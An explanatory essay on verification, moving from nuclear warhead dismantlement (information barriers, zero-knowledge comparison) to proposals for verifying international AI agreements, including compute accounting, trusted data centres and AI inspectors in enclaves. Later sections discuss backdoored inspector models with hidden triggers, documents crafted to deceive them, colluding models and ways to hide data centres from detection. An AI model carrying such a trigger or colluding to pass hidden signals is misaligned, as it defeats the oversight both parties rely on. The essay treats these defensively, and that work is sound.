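Suppose a state has promised to dismantle 100 warheads, and presents a sealed container that it says holds one of them. A gamma-ray detector could show whether the container holds plutonium, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping states without nuclear weapons to build them, so inspectors from those states must not learn the design even if their hosts would allow it.

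An information barrier is a device that measures secret data and shows only pass or fail. A detector sends its measurement to a small computer in a closed box, which compares it with an agreed criterion and lights a green or a red lamp. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a barrier that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239. If the threshold were 10 and the true ratio 15.7, the inspectors would see a green lamp and learn only that the ratio was above 10.

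A lump of weapons plutonium that had never been part of a warhead would also pass the test, so inspectors combine the barrier with seals, tags and cameras to track each container from the missile to the dismantling room.

Both states have to approve the measuring device. The inspected state must be sure that it does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its lamp shows the correct result. The inspectors would most like to take the device home and examine it after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets. So they have to check it beforehand or examine other copies.

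It helps with this if engineers from both states design the circuits and write the software together, keeping both as simple as possible. But a shared design does not prove that the installed device follows it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an attack that alters only the chemical treatment of parts of a chip. The attack adds no components and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya concludes that three decades of nuclear research have produced no electronics that rival states can both trust, apart from extremely simple chips.

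### Choosing a unit at random

The states can make tampering riskier by building ten identical boxes, taking five apart and using one of the others. If one box in ten is altered, the chance that it is among the five is 5/10, or 50%. If *k* boxes are altered, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(10 − *k*, 5)/C(10, 5),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Boxes altered | Chance that the examiners find one | Chance that an altered box goes into use undetected |
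|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A cheating state does best by altering a single box, and even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Taking nine boxes apart would raise the chance of catching it to 90%, but its chance of success would stay at 10%, because the altered box would be the one left over one time in ten. To reduce that chance to 1%, the states would need 100 boxes.

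Neither state should control which box is used. Each can pick a digit in secret and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal both digits, and the last digit of the sum identifies the box to use. If they picked 7 and 6, the sum is 13 and they use box 3. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. They can use the same method to choose which boxes to take apart.

These odds assume that the examiners recognise an altered box when they open it. If they notice the alteration only one time in five, the 50% falls to 10%. Random selection does not help if a supplier built the same undetectable fault into every box.

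### The exercises in Norway and Britain

The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007 (Mykkeltveit, 2012). Hoibraten (2011) calls their project the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, also took part.

Norway and Britain rehearsed inspections under invented names. Norway first played Torland, a state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, a state without them. Luvania's inspectors visited Torland's facilities in December 2008 and monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon the following year. In 2010 the countries swapped roles, and Britain hosted a visit that focused on how safety and security rules restrict what inspectors can do.

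The mock weapon in the UK-Norway Initiative's first exercises contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that this let both teams discuss every technical problem openly. Cobalt-60 was also easier to measure, because it has two strong, well-separated gamma-ray lines, while the isotopes of plutonium are much harder to tell apart. The exercises are therefore better evidence about procedures than about the barrier's accuracy on a real weapon.

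The later work on plutonium also covered how to interpret the barrier's results. A red lamp might mean that the container holds a fake, the detector is faulty or the threshold is too high, and the barrier hides the data that would show which.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting the secret data at all in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. The inspectors compare each warhead with a reference warhead, for example one that they picked at random from a deployed missile:

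1. The two states agree on a total count for every neutron detector, say 1,000.
2. The inspected state secretly preloads two matching sets of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, it preloads that one with about 700 counts.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under inspection.
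4. A beam of neutrons passes through both objects, and the inspectors read the totals.

If both warheads are genuine, every detector shows about 1,000. Behind a denser part of the weapon the numbers might be 850 and 150 instead of 700 and 300, but the inspectors see only the total. If somebody has removed plutonium and 400 neutrons get through instead of 300, the detector shows 1,100.

Random variation could still reveal the secret. Neutron counts that average 1,000 typically vary by about √1,000, or 32. If the preload were exactly 700 every time, only the other 300 counts would vary, by about √300, or 17, and the inspectors could work out the 300 from the spread of repeated readings. The preload must therefore vary in the same way as a real count with an average of 700. The sum of the two counts then follows the same distribution as a single count averaging 1,000, however the total is split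 between them, so the inspectors cannot work out the split from the spread.

A dishonest state might preload one set to suit a fake. But it does not know which set the inspectors will put behind the fake, so it has a 50% chance of escaping detection. Its chance of escaping detection in five independent inspections is 1/32, or about 3%.

The proposed detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics for anyone to alter. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built such a system and tested it on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). The system showed whether two arrangements matched without revealing what they were. At MIT, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian (2018) tested a related method that uses gamma rays and a foil whose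 composition the inspectors do not know. The method distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes.

Neither test used a real weapon. The method also depends on the reference warhead, because if that is a fake, identical fakes will pass.

### Proposals for agreements on AI

Inspectors can also check some rules about AI by making a comparison. If an agreement allows only approved models, they can compare a running model's fingerprint with a list of approved fingerprints. A limit on the size of training runs is harder to verify, because inspectors have to know what thousands of chips were doing for months.

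Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state has no undeclared computing large enough to break them. The paper proposes six layers of evidence:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | The states may not trust the chips' suppliers |
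| Network taps | Devices that both states have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors indicate the total computing, and secured chips repeat samples of the declared work | The states need secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
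| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. Suppose each layer misses a violation 30% of the time. Six independent layers would all miss it 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, of the time. But a secret programme with a small, loyal staff might defeat whistleblowing, interviews and human spies together. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all six miss the violation would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, about eleven times as high.

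*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for declared data centres. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of these, 200,000 remain unexplained. This is too little for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million, but 25 such data centres could complete one together. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in spreading training across many sites will make this problem worse. One remedy they favour is to limit the connections between small groups of chips, for example 128 per group. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data transfer, but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that a joint training run needs.

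Accounting at declared sites cannot find a hidden one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which a state can use without the other's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It also gives a way to evade each of these five. A state could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and a chip is easier to follow from the factory than to find later.

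### Data centres that both states can trust

Repeating a sample of the declared work would expose false declarations, but the computer that repeats it needs access to the other state's models and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a mutually trusted data centre, which every party believes is secure enough not to leak what it processes. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how this could work. The inspected state's computers publish commitments to their calculations as they run. Later, the state brings the data to a neutral data centre under joint supervision, where the commitments show whether the data is genuine and the inspectors' programs check it against the rules. The inspectors can keep their tests secret, so the inspected state cannot train a model to pass them.

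Both states would still have to trust the chips in the neutral data centre, and Cankaya doubts that rivals ever will. Cankaya's design requires each state to trust only its own chips:

1. A simple device on the data centre's outside connection computes fingerprints of all the traffic and sends out only those.
2. An optical splitter, in which strands of glass fibre are fused together, gives both states the same stream. The inspected state recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the device has sent nothing else, and keeps the original data.
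3. The inspecting state later picks fingerprints at random and demands the matching data.
4. The data goes into an isolated room inside the inspected state's own facility. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party.
5. All three repeat the work and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

The splitter has no logic to corrupt, and inspectors can examine it with a microscope. The inspected state re-sends the device's signals at random or batched times to stop the device from hiding messages in their timing. Another splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the signals are otherwise unchanged. As in refereed recomputation, the three groups must get identical results, so the data centre has to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together.

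Under the sampling rule used to test the arbiter, about 2,300 random checks that find no misreporting would show with 90% confidence that the inspected state had misreported less than 0.1% of its work. The number of checks needed is the same whether the data centre ran a million jobs or a billion.

If the inspecting state deliberately makes its computers disagree with the others, the absence of a result conveys one bit of information, and this leak is hard to close completely. Cankaya therefore suggests setting a limit on such faults and letting the inspected state investigate if they exceed it. The design also needs guards and cameras around the equipment, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

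### What works in 2026

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments allowed it. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews would also need relatively little preparation. States already use satellites and customs records to monitor other agreements.

Most of the technical methods are far less ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for AI chips in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial progress. Nobody has yet built computers secure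 enough for rival states to share, or found a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

Protected hardware with attestation is further along because companies already sell it. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used it in a demonstration where the participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely now. But its designers did not plan for attacks by great powers, and Harack would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

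Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots under way in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing was running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This is the firms' own account, and Amodo gives no results. Lucid's testbed is more useful for judging whether the equipment would withstand attacks by a hostile state.

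Amodo also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools. Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the US–China summit in May 2026, while Washington at first made no matching statement. In September Washington announced further talks and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government's announcement sets a limit on AI development that inspectors could verify.

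### An AI inspector for confidential records

Some promises concern things that no sensor can measure, such as what a company trained a model to do. The evidence is in documents, code and messages that the inspected state will not show to foreign officials. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes letting an AI inspector read them, which would in effect be an information barrier for documents. The two sides would first agree on the questions. The inspector would then read the records, ask for anything that seems to be missing, and answer only those questions. It would also report whether it had enough access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both sides would receive the report, and the inspector's copy of the records would then be deleted.

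Forethought considers this one of the harder tools on its list, because it would have to be extremely reliable, and suggests starting with financial audits and supply chain checks.

Roy Rinberg and colleagues have built a working prototype, which Rinberg describes in *Auditor in a box*. A language model with published weights runs in an enclave. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the instructions and the permitted outputs. A few lines of ordinary code can restrict each answer to yes or no, so that one run leaks at most one bit even if somebody corrupts the model. But ten well-chosen questions can together pick out one number from 1,024, so the inspected state should approve every question and limit how many the inspectors may ask.

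If the inspector reports a violation by mistake, the accused side can submit further evidence, which the model evaluates inside the enclave. A public log records every appeal, so nobody can secretly try one explanation after another until the model accepts it.

The two states would need to verify different things about such an inspector:

| What must be true | Who is harmed if it is false | Possible check |
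|---|---|---|
| The agreed model and instructions are running | Both | Attestation, if both accept the hardware |
| Only the agreed answers leave | The inspected state | Short output code and an isolated machine |
| The inspector's copy of the records is gone afterwards | The inspected state | Keep the machine on its territory and destroy the storage |
| The records are genuine and complete | The inspecting state | Commitments made when staff created the records, and visits to the site |
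| The model understands the records | Both | Trial cases with known answers |
| Hidden text in the records cannot sway the model | The inspecting state | Attacks by independent experts |

The records are probably the weakest point. A state that controls them can leave out a secret project or write a false history of it. Rinberg points out that an answer about one set of records does not rule out that the state is doing something elsewhere. He suggests that human auditors first get wide access and decide which questions matter, then return regularly to check that the inspector is still connected to the real systems.

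### Whose model should do the inspecting

If the inspecting state trained the model, the inspected state would worry that the model had another task hidden in its weights. For example, it might falsely report a violation whenever the records mention a certain training technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the inspecting state would have learned that its rival uses the technique. If the inspected state trained the model, the inspecting state would worry that a particular phrase in the records would make the model report no violation.

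Random selection helps with inspecting equipment because one unit may differ from the others, and an expert who opens it has some chance of noticing. Every copy of a model is the same, so choosing one at random does not make a fault easier to recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem implies that a state could hide a trigger in the model that the other state might never find.

A model with published weights from a third country would reduce the suspicion, but the inspected state could test thousands of misleading documents on its own copy and submit only the ones that fooled it. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but at least one side would then have to accept a model it had never examined.

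One reader of Rinberg's post proposed using five models from companies in five countries and releasing only the majority's answer. At least three models would have to collude to pass on a hidden signal, and a document written to deceive one model might not deceive the others. This protection is weaker if the models tend to make the same errors, so before relying on the panel, the two states could have experts attack all five models and count how often a single document deceives at least three.

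### From a finding to a response

A finding does not force the violator to stop, even if both states accept it. In Cankaya's account, as with the operator's bond, the threat of detection deters cheating only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss that follows, exceeds the expected gain. Better equipment raises the chance of detection, but the loss depends on what other governments are willing to do. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter the violation. Rival states also seldom have a neutral party able to hold a bond for them.

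States confronted with evidence of a violation have sometimes corrected it and sometimes left the agreement. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade one. The Soviet Union denied any violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council after samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

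Evidence from computers may be easier to dispute than a photograph of a radar. A mismatch between two fingerprints can come from cheating, a programming error or a stray particle that flips one bit in memory. If inspectors checked a million jobs a day and one honest job in 100,000 failed by accident, there would be ten false alarms a day, and a violator could claim that a real violation was also a false alarm. If the inspecting state treated every alarm as a breach, the agreement would soon collapse.

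Cankaya recommends that the states first measure the ordinary rate of faults and agree on how an investigation will proceed. They might repeat the calculation, then examine more of the surrounding data, then send inspectors to the machine, continuing until they can attribute the mismatch to error or intent. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, so a state could not avoid a finding by stopping the investigation halfway.

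The states could also build the response into the hardware, for instance with chips that stop working after a violation. Whoever controlled such a mechanism could use it to disable a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the accused state is one of those parties and approval must be unanimous, it can veto its own punishment, but without a veto it may never agree to install the chips.
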